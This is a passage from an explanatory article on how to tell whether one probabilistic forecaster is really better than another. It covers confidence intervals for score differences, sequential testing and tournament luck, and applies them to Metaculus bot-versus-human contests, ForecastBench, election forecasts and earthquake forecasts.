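The third step replaces an unknown variance with an upper limit. Once both forecasts are fixed, only y is random for each event. Changing y from 0 to 1 changes the score difference by 2(q_B − q_A), so the variance of the score difference is 4(q_A − q_B)²p(1 − p). Nobody knows p, but p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, so the variance is at most (q_A − q_B)².

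In MacKay's example, two forecasters answer 100 questions, and their probabilities typically differ by 0.1. The standard error of the difference between their average scores is then at most 0.1/√100 = 0.01, so a difference of 0.02 is at least two standard errors from zero and hard to attribute to luck. That difference is small relative to typical scores of around 0.25 because most of the 0.25 is irreducible loss that both forecasters share.

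The standard error depends on how much the forecasters disagree, so 0.02 is not a general threshold. If their forecasts typically differ by only 0.01, a score difference of 0.002 over the same 100 questions is just as notable. Questions on which they agree exactly provide no evidence about which forecaster is better. If they agree on all but five questions, the comparison depends on five outcomes, and the normal approximation behind the interval is unreliable.

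Pairing the scores also removes most of the noise. Suppose 100 independent events each have an 85% chance, and the forecasts are 80% and 90%. The standard errors of the two average scores are 0.021 and 0.029. Treating the averages as unrelated would give their difference a standard error of 0.036, but the correct figure is 0.007 because a run of unlikely outcomes worsens both averages. Two forecasters' separate intervals can therefore overlap heavily even when the interval for the difference excludes zero, so overlapping error bars on a leaderboard are a poor test of whether one forecaster is better.

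MacKay applies a version of this reasoning to his own win in the York football tournament. He suggests that, over 64 matches with three possible results each, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin is above about 0.02. His margin was 0.002, so he concludes that he probably got lucky. He thinks the leading players' ranks could be determined only to within three to five places.

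### Rain in Queens

Lai and colleagues used the method to measure how much accuracy rain forecasts lose with each extra day of lead time. They studied the US National Weather Service's forecasts for Queens, New York, from 8 June 2007 to 31 March 2009. The one-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.125. The table compares each longer forecast with the one issued a day later for the same date, so a positive difference means the extra day of lead time made the score worse.

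| Lead times compared | Score difference | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days and 1 day | 0.021 | 0.011 to 0.031 | Yes |
| 3 days and 2 days | 0.012 | 0.001 to 0.023 | Yes |
| 4 days and 3 days | 0.020 | 0.008 to 0.032 | Yes |
| 5 days and 4 days | 0.010 | −0.001 to 0.021 | No |
| 6 days and 5 days | 0.015 | 0.004 to 0.026 | Yes |
| 7 days and 6 days | 0.007 | −0.003 to 0.017 | No |

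A difference is significant here if its interval excludes zero. The six differences add up to 0.085, so the seven-day forecasts scored about 0.210.

The fifth day's estimated loss of accuracy, 0.010, is almost the same as the third day's, 0.012. The two intervals are also nearly the same, although only the fifth day's includes zero, by a small margin. That difference does not justify concluding that the fifth day brings no loss. A pause in the decline between the fourth and fifth days would be odd, and the data give no good reason to believe there was one.

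The intervals are also wider than they need to be. They assume that p(1 − p) is 0.25 every day, but the one-day score of 0.125 includes all the irreducible loss, so the average p(1 − p) is probably no more than about 0.125. If that value also applied to the days on which the forecasts changed most, the intervals would shrink by about 30%, and the added loss from the fifth day would be significant. But those days may well have been the most uncertain, so the evaluator can't assume that the average applies to them.

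Grouping similar events, as is done for the adjusted Brier score, gives a better estimate of the variance. Lai and colleagues simulated three comparisons of two forecasters over 300 events. In one comparison, events in the same group had unequal probabilities. The average estimated standard error was within 2% of the correct value in all three comparisons, but the estimate from a single run could be about 25% too low or too high.

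### Events that affect one another

Wet days tend to follow wet days, so the Queens outcomes were not independent. Lai and colleagues therefore define p as the probability of rain given everything that had happened up to the day before. The surprise, y − p, then averages zero whatever the earlier weather was. Surprises on different days are uncorrelated, so their variances add as they would for independent events. The evaluator doesn't need a model of the weather, but both forecasts must be fixed before the outcome.

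Forecasters are harder to compare when events resolve together. On an election night, for example, one polling error can affect fifty states at once. Lai and colleagues include any such shared influence in the events' probabilities and treat the outcomes as independent given those probabilities. Their interval therefore compares the forecasters' performance given that night's polling error. It doesn't allow for the chance that a different error would have favored the other forecaster, which matters to anyone choosing whom to trust at the next election.

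Including that chance can make the interval much wider. If the score differences on n events all have the same variance, and every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the events were independent. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 10.8, so the average is about as precise as one from five independent events.

Economists usually compare forecasts with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It also starts from the average score difference, but it estimates the variance from the differences themselves, including how they move together over time:

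variance of the average ≈ [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)]/n.

Here γ₀ is the variance of a single difference and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. If neighboring differences have a correlation of 0.3 and more distant ones have none, the standard error is √1.6, or about 1.26, times what it would be if the differences were independent. Dividing the average difference by its standard error gives the test statistic.

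The Diebold–Mariano test treats the observed period as a sample from a longer history. If A does better in wet spells and the period contained an unusual number of them, the test treats the resulting advantage as luck. This answers a broader question than who did better on the observed days, but it requires the stronger assumption that the average difference in score and its correlations stay stable over time. Lai and colleagues note that the test also requires technical conditions that Diebold and Mariano did not state.

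The average difference can also be zero over a year if A is better in winter and B in summer, even though a user would get better forecasts by switching between them. In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed a test of whether information available in advance predicts which forecast will do better. The test compares whole forecasting methods, including how each estimates its model and how much past data it uses.

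### Checking the results as they arrive

A 95% confidence interval has its stated coverage only if the evaluator computes it once, after a number of events chosen beforehand, but people who run leaderboards check results repeatedly. If two forecasters are equally good and an evaluator computes an ordinary interval after each of ten equal batches of events, using all the data so far, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is about 19% instead of 5%. An evaluator who keeps collecting data and checking will eventually find a statistically significant difference between two equally good forecasters.

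In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas solve this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every event, and there is a 95% probability that all of the intervals, however many there are, contain the average true difference up to their respective events. The evaluator can check the intervals at any time and stop for any reason, including a favorable result.

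The price is a wider interval. For the Brier score, a standard formula for the half-width after n events is

√[(V + r) × ln((V + r)/(0.0025r))]/n,

where V is the sum of the squared gaps between the two forecasts and r is a positive number that the evaluator chooses in advance. With forecasts 0.1 apart, setting r to 0.126 makes the interval about as narrow as possible at 100 events. The half-width is then 0.030, compared with 0.020 for an ordinary interval. At 1,000 events the figures are 0.010 and 0.006. MacKay's notable gap of 0.02 over 100 questions would no longer be enough if the evaluator had been checking all along.

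Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel (2022) developed a sequential test that works like a bet. Suppose again that A says 60% and B says 70%. The hypothesis is that A's expected score is at least as good as B's, which is true if the chance of rain is 65% or less. An imaginary gambler who doubts the hypothesis starts with $1 and bets a tenth of their money. If it rains, the money grows by 5.4%, and if it stays dry, it shrinks by 10%. At a 65% chance of rain, the bet is fair, and below that it loses on average. The gambler makes a similar bet on each new event.

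If the hypothesis is true every time, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The evaluator can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as that happens, without having planned when to stop. Rejection shows that B had the better expected score on at least some events, but not that B was better on average, which is the question Choe and Ramdas address.

### Many entrants

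In a tournament with hundreds of entrants, there are hundreds of chances for someone to score well by luck. MacKay considers events with a true probability of 50% and a forecaster whose probabilities are 10 points off. Over 100 events, this forecaster has about a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. If 30 such forecasters enter and their errors are unrelated, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of them beats that person.

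The more accurate of two forecasters is more likely to win a contest between them. But *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2021), by the mathematician David Aldous, shows that when many forecasters of widely varying ability compete, the winner may well not be one of the most accurate.

For example, suppose there are 100 events, each with a true probability of 50%, and six groups of 100 entrants. Everyone in a group misses the true probability by the same amount on every event, too high or too low at random.

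| Error on each event | Expected Brier score | Typical best score in the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 5 points | 0.253 | 0.240 |
| 10 points | 0.260 | 0.235 |
| 15 points | 0.273 | 0.235 |
| 20 points | 0.290 | 0.240 |
| 30 points | 0.340 | 0.265 |

The winner will probably come from the groups that were off by 10 or 15 points. The perfect forecasters all score exactly 0.250 and have no chance. The spread of scores within a group grows in proportion to the error, while the average penalty grows with the square of the error. Moderate errors therefore add little to the average penalty but spread the scores enough to produce a few very lucky entrants. With larger errors, the added penalty eventually outweighs any gain from luck.

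Real tournaments are less extreme. Few consist entirely of coin tosses, and entrants read the same news and make many of the same mistakes, so they don't get hundreds of separate chances to be lucky. Still, an interval for the winner's lead over the runner-up is misleading if the evaluator calculates it as though those two had been chosen beforehand.

One remedy is to choose the contestants using one set of questions and compare them on another. Metaculus did this in its spring 2026 contest between professional forecasters and AI bots. It picked the ten best bots using 198 questions that the professionals hadn't answered, then compared the two teams on 99 other questions. Any luck that helped those ten bots qualify therefore didn't count in the comparison.

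The same problem arises when evaluators look for the reasons behind good scores. Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers and tested whether each of 33 features of the bots was linked to performance. Four were significant at the 5% level, although one or two would be expected to be so by chance alone, and none remained significant after Metaculus adjusted for the number of tests.

### "No significant difference" is not "equal"

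Metaculus scores its contests between professionals and bots by the log score. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A positive score means the bots did better, and 0 means the teams did equally well. For example, the bots score about −5 if they gave the actual outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 63%. Some of the questions ask for a number or a choice between several options, so the overall results don't reflect only yes-or-no questions.

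*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer season by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This means that if the teams were equal, a gap of at least 0.26 in either direction would occur 93.5% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the teams are equal.

A p-value of 0.935 means the estimate is about 0.08 standard errors from zero, so its standard error must be about 3.2 points. The last interval in the table is based on this standard error, and the others are Metaculus's own.

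| Season | Bot team's score (higher is better) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer result is compatible with the professionals leading by 6 points and with the bots leading by nearly as much. To show that two forecasters are practically equal, an evaluator has to decide how small a gap is negligible and then confirm that the interval lies entirely within that range. If 5 points counted as negligible, the spring interval would qualify but the summer one would not. The spring season is therefore better evidence that the teams are close, even though the summer score is closer to zero. Metaculus still warned in its spring analysis against confusing that result with a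 tie.

The bots gained nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, about four times the standard error of the change, so that improvement is well established. The further gain of about 1 point by the summer is indistinguishable from noise (p = 0.784).

The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, which would be very unlikely if each question were a fair coin toss. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly even. The average is the better guide, because a count of wins isn't a proper comparison. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 71% will beat one who says 70% in 70% of cases, despite being slightly wrong.

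The individual rankings also favored the professionals more than the team comparison did, with professionals taking nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer. This is some evidence of their skill, but Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, since ranking more individuals creates more chances for someone to be misplaced by luck.

### ForecastBench and forecasters with no questions in common

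Pairing is impossible if the forecasters never answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has this problem. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes the original benchmark, which had 1,000 questions and two human comparison groups, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). New AI systems answer new questions every few weeks, but the superforecasters last took part in 2024.

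ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, which is meant to make scores comparable between forecasters who answered different questions. It models each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question, and noise. Fitting the model to all the scores together produces an estimate of each question's difficulty. The estimate depends on forecasters who answered questions from more than one period.

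Suppose an old model scored 0.20 on the 2024 questions and 0.15 on the 2026 questions. The later questions then appear easier by 0.05. If the superforecasters scored 0.12 on the first set and a new AI system scores 0.08 on the second, the new system's raw score is better by 0.04. But the superforecasters beat the old model by 0.08 and the new system beats it by 0.07, so after adjusting for difficulty, the superforecasters are ahead by 0.01.

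The adjustment handles irreducible loss well, because a question that is intrinsically harder to predict raises everyone's expected score by the same amount. Changes in the old model's excess loss, however, can distort the adjustment. If the model's knowledge becomes increasingly outdated, its scores on recent questions will get worse, those questions will look harder than they are, and every new system will get too much credit. In the example, if the old model would have scored 0.13 on the 2026 questions with up-to-date knowledge, the superforecasters' adjusted lead should be 0.03. A real benchmark has many linking forecasters, which averages out their individual differences but not a decline that they all share.

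In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute tested the hypothesis of equal accuracy by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the results on many random resamples of the data. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

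All four p-values are above the usual 5% threshold, but they are not equally good evidence of parity. A one-sided p-value of 0.14 means that two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least that large in that direction by chance about one time in seven. As in the Metaculus contest, failing to find a difference supports parity only to the extent that the test could have detected one. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time. It also considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

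Evidence from different kinds of question strengthens the case that one forecaster is better than another. ForecastBench takes some questions from databases, such as economic statistics and share prices, and others from prediction platforms. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the database questions in May 2026, and 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. By then, Cassi's system had also become the first identified system to move ahead of the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions.

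Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes the importance of that lead. In *Not So Fast*, the company argues that many platform questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really database questions. It also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices, citing a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices. Copying doesn't make a forecast less accurate, so the objection doesn't undermine the claim that a system's scores match the superforecasters', but it is a good reason not to assume that the system would do as well on a question for which no market exists.

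Some retellings state the finding more strongly. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, defines parity as being statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. The Cup provides direct evidence because people and bots compete on the same questions, and de Neufville notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026. They are clearly competitive with very good human forecasters. Giving AI systems and superforecasters the same questions again on ForecastBench could show more directly whether the AI systems are slightly worse, equal or already better, and the institute planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026.

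## Working out how many outcomes a comparison needs

Before anyone makes a forecast, an evaluator can estimate how many events a comparison needs. To do this, the evaluator has to guess the true probabilities and decide how small an error is worth detecting.

Suppose forecaster A reports the true probability p of every event and forecaster B is always off by δ. On one event, B's Brier score minus A's is

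(p + δ − y)² − (p − y)² = δ² + 2δ(p − y).

The last term averages zero, so the mean difference is δ², which is B's excess loss. The standard deviation of y is √(p(1 − p)), so the standard deviation of the difference is 2δ√(p(1 − p)). Averaging over n independent events leaves the mean at δ² but divides the standard deviation by √n. For the mean to be z standard deviations above zero, the evaluator needs

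n = z² × 4p(1 − p)/δ².

The value of z depends on how sure the evaluator wants to be that A will have the better average score. Setting z = 1.645 gives a 95% chance of this. Because δ is squared, halving the error to be detected quadruples the number of events needed.

This explains the 16% in MacKay's tournament example. With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the average difference after 100 events has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.01 each. After 400 events, B's chance of winning falls to about 2%.

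Being ahead is easier than being ahead by a statistically significant margin. With z = 1.645, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero in A's favor only about 38% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a z of about 2.8, which takes nearly three times as many events. The table assumes that every event has a true probability of 50%.

| B's error | Events for A to lead 95% of the time | Events for an 80% chance of a significant lead |
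|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 68 | 196 |
| 10 points | 271 | 785 |
| 5 points | 1,080 | 3,140 |
| 1 point | 27,000 | 78,500 |

If the true probability is 90%, outcomes are less noisy and each of these numbers falls by 64%.

Real contests rarely include anyone who knows p. When two forecasters each give one fixed probability to a series of similar events, the one closer to the observed frequency has the better Brier score. The number of events needed therefore depends on how far p is from the midpoint between the two forecasts, m:

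n = z² × p(1 − p)/(p − m)².

If p is 50% and the forecasts are 45% and 57%, their midpoint is 51%, and the better forecaster needs about 6,800 events to have a 95% chance of leading. Forecasts of 60% and 61% need only about 60 events, even though they are much closer together, because both are well above p.

### Telling 89% from 85%

Presidential elections happen every four years, so even a modest sample takes a long time to collect. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) imagine an election that repeats indefinitely, with a favorite who always has an 89% chance of winning, which was FiveThirtyEight's final probability for Joe Biden in 2020. They ask how long it would take for a perfect forecaster, who says 89% every time, to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than a rival who gives a lower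 probability.

| Rival's forecast | Elections needed | Years | Elections according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 28 | 7 |
| 65% | 18 | 72 | 18 |
| 75% | 51 | 204 | 54 |
| 80% | 123 | 492 | 131 |
| 85% | 647 | 2,588 | 662 |

For the last row, the formula gives 2.706 × 4 × 0.89 × 0.11/0.04² = 662. The exact figures differ slightly because the favorite can win only a whole number of elections, which the formula doesn't account for.

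The paper also says that absolute error gives identical results, but its formula for absolute error contradicts this, so the 2,588 years are correct only for the Brier score. Under absolute error, the 89% forecaster scores better than every less confident rival as soon as the favorite has won more than half the elections. The chance of that after three elections is 97%, so every row of the table would be 12 years. A forecaster who always said 100% would overtake the perfect forecaster just as quickly, which is the usual problem with absolute error.

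A second comparison ignores probabilities and counts how many winners a forecaster and a coin-flipping pundit each call correctly. Grimmer and colleagues consider a forecaster who is right 75% of the time, which matches FiveThirtyEight's record of three correct calls in four elections. After one election, this forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 50% chance of being tied and a 12.5% chance of being behind. The chance of being ahead reaches 95% after 24 elections, or 96 years. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs 6 elections to reach that chance, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 559.

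The forecaster who is right 75% of the time has a 95% chance of calling more than half the winners correctly after only nine elections. The other 15 elections in that wait are needed because the pundit, who guesses by coin flip, sometimes does well by luck.

### Why fifty states are not fifty trials

Each presidential election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, and using them might reduce the number of elections needed to compare forecasts. To find out by how much, Grimmer and colleagues simulated up to 1,000 elections, drawing a complete electoral map for each from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model. They treated this model as the truth, so its forecast was perfect by construction. They compared it with forecasts from The Economist and a site called The Cycle, prices from the prediction market PredictIt, and FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast.

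The table shows how many elections passed before the middle 95% of simulated score differences excluded zero.

| Rival | Brier score on states | State winners called correctly | Squared error in electoral votes | Absolute error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 14 | 27 | 29 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 529 | 653 |
| PredictIt | 22 | 23 | 33 | 44 |
| The Economist | 21 | 317 | 302 | over 1,000 |

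The Brier score on states was the fastest measure for every rival, but it still took 56 years of outcomes to identify a forecast that was four years out of date. Separating The Economist's forecast from the perfect one takes 84 years by one measure and more than 4,000 by another.

These times are probably too short, because the simulation repeats the 2020 election under the same conditions, while in reality the electorate, the polls and the forecasters' methods all change. The simulation also can't show that FiveThirtyEight was better than The Economist in 2020, since that is one of its assumptions. And the forecaster who does best on the states may not do best on the presidency, because a few large swing states matter far more to the national result.

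State results help so little because they tend to miss in the same direction. Grimmer and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections, with the same accuracy everywhere. If σ² is the variance of a single call and ρ is the correlation between any two calls in the same election, then

variance of the estimated accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

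Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with more elections. At a correlation of 0.2, 50 states provide only about as much information as five independent results. Using 3,000 counties instead would add little, because no number of places can provide more information than 1/ρ independent results, which is 5 here. Counties are also likely to be even more strongly correlated than states, since neighboring places share polling errors and campaigns.

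For example, Donald Trump won all seven swing states in the 2024 election. Seven independent coin tosses would all land the same way only one time in 64, but a single polling error of a couple of points could easily tip seven close states the same way.

### What vote margins add

Nate Silver's final forecast in 2024 gave each candidate a 50% chance, according to *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025). Its Brier score would be 0.25 whoever won, so knowing the winner could not help anyone judge the forecast. The vote count was more informative. RealClearPolitics' polling average had the popular vote tied at 48.5% each, and Trump won it by about 1.5 points, so the average missed the margin by about 1.5 points.

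In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman bases his main objection to Grimmer and colleagues on this difference. Gelman, who worked on The Economist's forecast, accepts their mathematics but thinks they should have judged forecasts by the vote margin. Forecasters predict margins as well as winners. Models based on the economy and incumbency correctly identified the favorites in 1984, 1988, 1992 and 1996, so treating those elections as coin flips would have been ridiculous.

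A rough calculation suggests that in a landslide, the vote share can separate two forecasters much better than the winner alone. Suppose one forecaster expected Ronald Reagan to win 60% of the two-party vote in 1984 and another expected 50%, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. Reagan won about 59%, which favors the first forecast by about 85 to 1. The fact that he won could favor a forecaster by at most 2 to 1 over one who gave him a 50% chance of winning. But the vote share's advantage depends on how precise the second forecast was. If its standard deviation were 10 points, the ratio would fall from 85 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

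Margins help much less in comparisons between two good forecasts. Assume that the favorite's margin varies around its expected value in a bell curve of known width. Chances of 89% and 85% then correspond to expected leads of 1.23 and 1.04 standard deviations, a difference of 0.19. The earlier derivation works for squared errors in the margin too, and gives

n = 4z²/0.19² ≈ 300 elections.

This is less than half the 662 elections needed with wins and losses, but it is still 1,200 years.

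Elliott Morris, who then ran FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, raised further objections in comments that Gelman published. He pointed out that random guesses would do badly on safe states, such as Wyoming for the Republicans and Connecticut for the Democrats. He is right that one election is enough to show that forecasters beat random guessing, but random guessing is a very weak benchmark. Morris proposed a harder one, a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time, with some allowance for change. He also suggested testing whether polls beat guessing, because forecasters depend on polls and there are far more polls to check.

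Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who called 85% of winners correctly from 1980 onwards could not be reliably distinguished from a coin-flipping pundit until 2028. It would take even longer to distinguish the forecaster from a pundit who recognized the obvious landslides. Gelman answered that this comparison again considers only who won. His answer is convincing for coin flips. Their point about smarter pundits is also convincing, because a pundit can match any published forecast by repeating it.

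The two sides disagree less about the more practical question of which serious forecast to trust. Gelman thinks results can discredit some very bad forecasts, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016, but agrees that nobody can choose between reasonable ones on accuracy alone. Grimmer and colleagues accept that models based on the economy are useful for understanding politics, and that averaging polls is better than fixating on one or two outliers. But they don't think this justifies trusting the published probabilities. They argue that if nobody can evaluate those probabilities, a daily change in a candidate's chances may be no more meaningful than a television pundit's musings. Gelman calls this a slight overstatement, because flaws in a model's design can be visible before any votes come in. He pointed out some in FiveThirtyEight's presidential model in October 2020.

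Even measured in vote shares, the record so far supports their shared conclusion. Poll-based forecasts were closer to the result in 2008 and 2012, and forecasts based on economic and political conditions were closer in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, their average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively.

Scoring forecasts on vote margins instead of winners can also change which forecaster appears to be ahead. *Scoring 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Predictions* compares forecasts by which states each candidate won, and a commenter on it calculated that The Economist had beaten FiveThirtyEight. Another commenter pointed out that Biden had won most of the closest states, so the vote shares were better for Trump than the list of winners suggests. A forecaster who was too optimistic about Biden could therefore score well on winners but badly on vote shares.

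Betting markets offer another kind of evidence. The economist Rajiv Sethi and colleagues proposed giving an imaginary trader a model's beliefs and checking whether the trader makes money as prices change. Crane and Vinson, in *Models vs. Markets*, found that FiveThirtyEight and PredictIt performed about equally in 2020 on traditional measures, but FiveThirtyEight beat PredictIt overall on a market-based score that ignored fees. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, that no model beat the market on the headline contract, though some convincingly beat it in less prominent races.

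Daily prices provide many more numbers than elections do, but no more outcomes. If a trader holds a contract until election night, their profit depends on a single result. A trader who sells before then profits by predicting what other traders will soon believe, which may or may not be closer to the truth.

Grimmer and colleagues don't seem to have published a later version with an answer based on margins. Grimmer's Stanford page for 2025–26 lists no journal article from the project, and Westwood's Dartmouth page lists the paper as under review with a slightly different title.

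### Rare events

With rare events, an evaluator can have thousands of outcomes and still learn little, because nearly all of them are zeros. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, and the sample-size formula simplifies to

expected number of occurrences needed = np ≈ 4z²/(δ/p)².

How reliably a comparison identifies the better forecaster depends on how many events happen and how large the error is relative to the true probability p. If each event has a 1% chance and one forecaster says 1.1%, a perfect forecaster, who says 1%, will have the better score 95% of the time after about 108,000 forecasts, enough for about 1,080 events to happen.

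Earthquake researchers divide a region into cells and forecast the chance of an earthquake in each. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) calculated in advance how often different scores would identify the better of two forecasts. They considered 10,000 independent cells, all with the same earthquake probability, and compared a forecast of 0.1% per cell with one a third as large. They chose a winner only if a 95% interval for the score difference excluded zero. The table also includes a gambling score, which treats each forecast as a bet against a reference forecast of 0.5%.

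| True probability | Score | No winner | Correct forecast wins | Wrong forecast wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 79.1% | 20.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Log | 69.6% | 30.3% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Gambling | 66.7% | under 0.01% | 33.3% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 84.5% | 15.5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.033% | Log | 84.5% | 15.5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.033% | Gambling | 0.7% | 99.3% | under 0.01% |

The Brier and log scores almost never select the wrong forecast, but they usually can't select either one. If the true probability is 0.1%, about 10 cells will have an earthquake, but selecting the correct forecast takes at least 13 under the Brier score and 12 under the log score. The log score's threshold is lower because the two forecasts tie at about 6.1 earthquakes under it, compared with 6.7, the midpoint of their predictions, under the Brier score.

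By the formula above, the evaluator needs about 70 earthquakes, or roughly 70,000 cells, for an 80% chance of a significant Brier result. Cutting the same region into smaller cells wouldn't help, because it adds cells but no earthquakes. The evaluator has to cover a larger area or wait longer. Earthquakes also cluster, so the number needed is probably higher.

Serafini and colleagues then treated a real forecast for Italy as the truth, with probabilities that differed across its 8,993 cells. Each rival forecast was the true one with every probability multiplied by the same factor. For the Brier score, the usual 95% intervals were too narrow or too wide, depending on the rival. For the log score, they contained the true difference 88% to 96% of the time. With rivals of this kind, the Brier score weights each earthquake in proportion to its cell's probability, so a few high-risk cells can dominate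 the result, while the log score weights all earthquakes almost equally.

The gambling score's failure is more serious, because researchers had already used it to rank forecasts in real earthquake experiments. Each forecaster in effect bets on every cell, and the winners share the pool. If p̄ is the average of the competing forecasts, a forecaster who says q can expect to gain

(q − p̄)(p − p̄)/[p̄(1 − p̄)].

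The gambling score rewards forecasts for being below the average forecast when that average is too high, even if they are also below the true probability. If the true probability is 0.1% and the only opponent is the 0.5% reference, an accurate forecast gains 1.34 units per 1,000 cells on average. A forecast one third as high gains 1.46, and a forecast of zero gains 1.50. This is why, in the table, the gambling score selects the lower forecast a third of the time when the higher one is correct, and essentially never selects the higher one.

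If only two forecasts compete and bet directly against each other, the expected gambling score is proportional to the difference in their expected Brier scores, so the better one has the advantage. With three or more forecasts, the score is improper, and adding a poor forecast to the pool can change which of the others ranks higher. Serafini and colleagues recommend replacing it with the Brier or log score, which need no extra data. They also recommend checking, before the observations arrive, whether a score is likely to distinguish the competing forecasts.

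## Checking calibration and knowing what a pass is worth

Calibration is the match between forecasts and observed frequencies, and an evaluator can check it by pooling many events. Some forecasters are badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year predictions between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a probability of 65%, but 15% came true, while pessimists gave bleak scenarios 70%, and 12% came true.

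A pass is harder to interpret. The forecaster may be good, but the record may also be too short to reveal their errors, or they may have given the same forecast every day. In theory, they may even know nothing about the events and have passed because they knew how the test worked.

### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram compares forecasts with observed frequencies. The evaluator has to:

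1. Sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. Calculate the average forecast in each bin and the share of its events that happened.
3. Plot that share against the average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie close to the diagonal.
4. Add an interval to each point.

Suppose one bin holds 40 forecasts near 70%, and 24 of the events happened, or 60%. If the events were independent and each had a 70% chance, the evaluator should expect 28 to happen, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 2.9. The actual count is 1.4 standard deviations too low. About 95% of the time, a calibrated forecaster's result in this bin would fall within

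70% ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/40), or roughly 56% to 84%.

So an observed frequency of 60% is unremarkable. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) call a range like this, centered on the diagonal, a consistency band in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. A confidence band is centered on the observed frequency instead and covers the long-run frequencies that would fit the data, here about 45% to 75%.

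This pass is weak evidence of calibration, because the confidence interval includes 50%, so the 40 outcomes would also fit a forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true half the time. If the long-run frequency were 60%, a check on 40 forecasts would detect the miscalibration only about 31% of the time. With 400 forecasts and 240 events, the same ten-point gap would be 4.4 standard deviations.

Checking many bins creates the opposite risk, that a calibrated forecaster will look miscalibrated by chance. With ten bins, such a forecaster has about a 40% chance that at least one point will fall outside its 95% range. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, uses 99.5% ranges for ten bins, which widens the range above to about 50% to 90%.

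Independence is too strong an assumption for daily weather. Lai and colleagues describe a test from 1993, by Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Philip Dawid, that does without it:

Σ ξ(y − q) / √[Σ ξ²q(1 − q)].

Here ξ is a weight that the evaluator must fix before each outcome. If the forecasts are correct, the result is approximately standard normal over a long record. Setting ξ to 1 for forecasts near 70% and to 0 for all others gives −4/2.9, the same 1.4 standard deviations. Like Lai and colleagues' interval for comparing forecasters, the test allows for clustered wet days, but it does not work for events that all resolve on the same night.

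### How bins change the verdict

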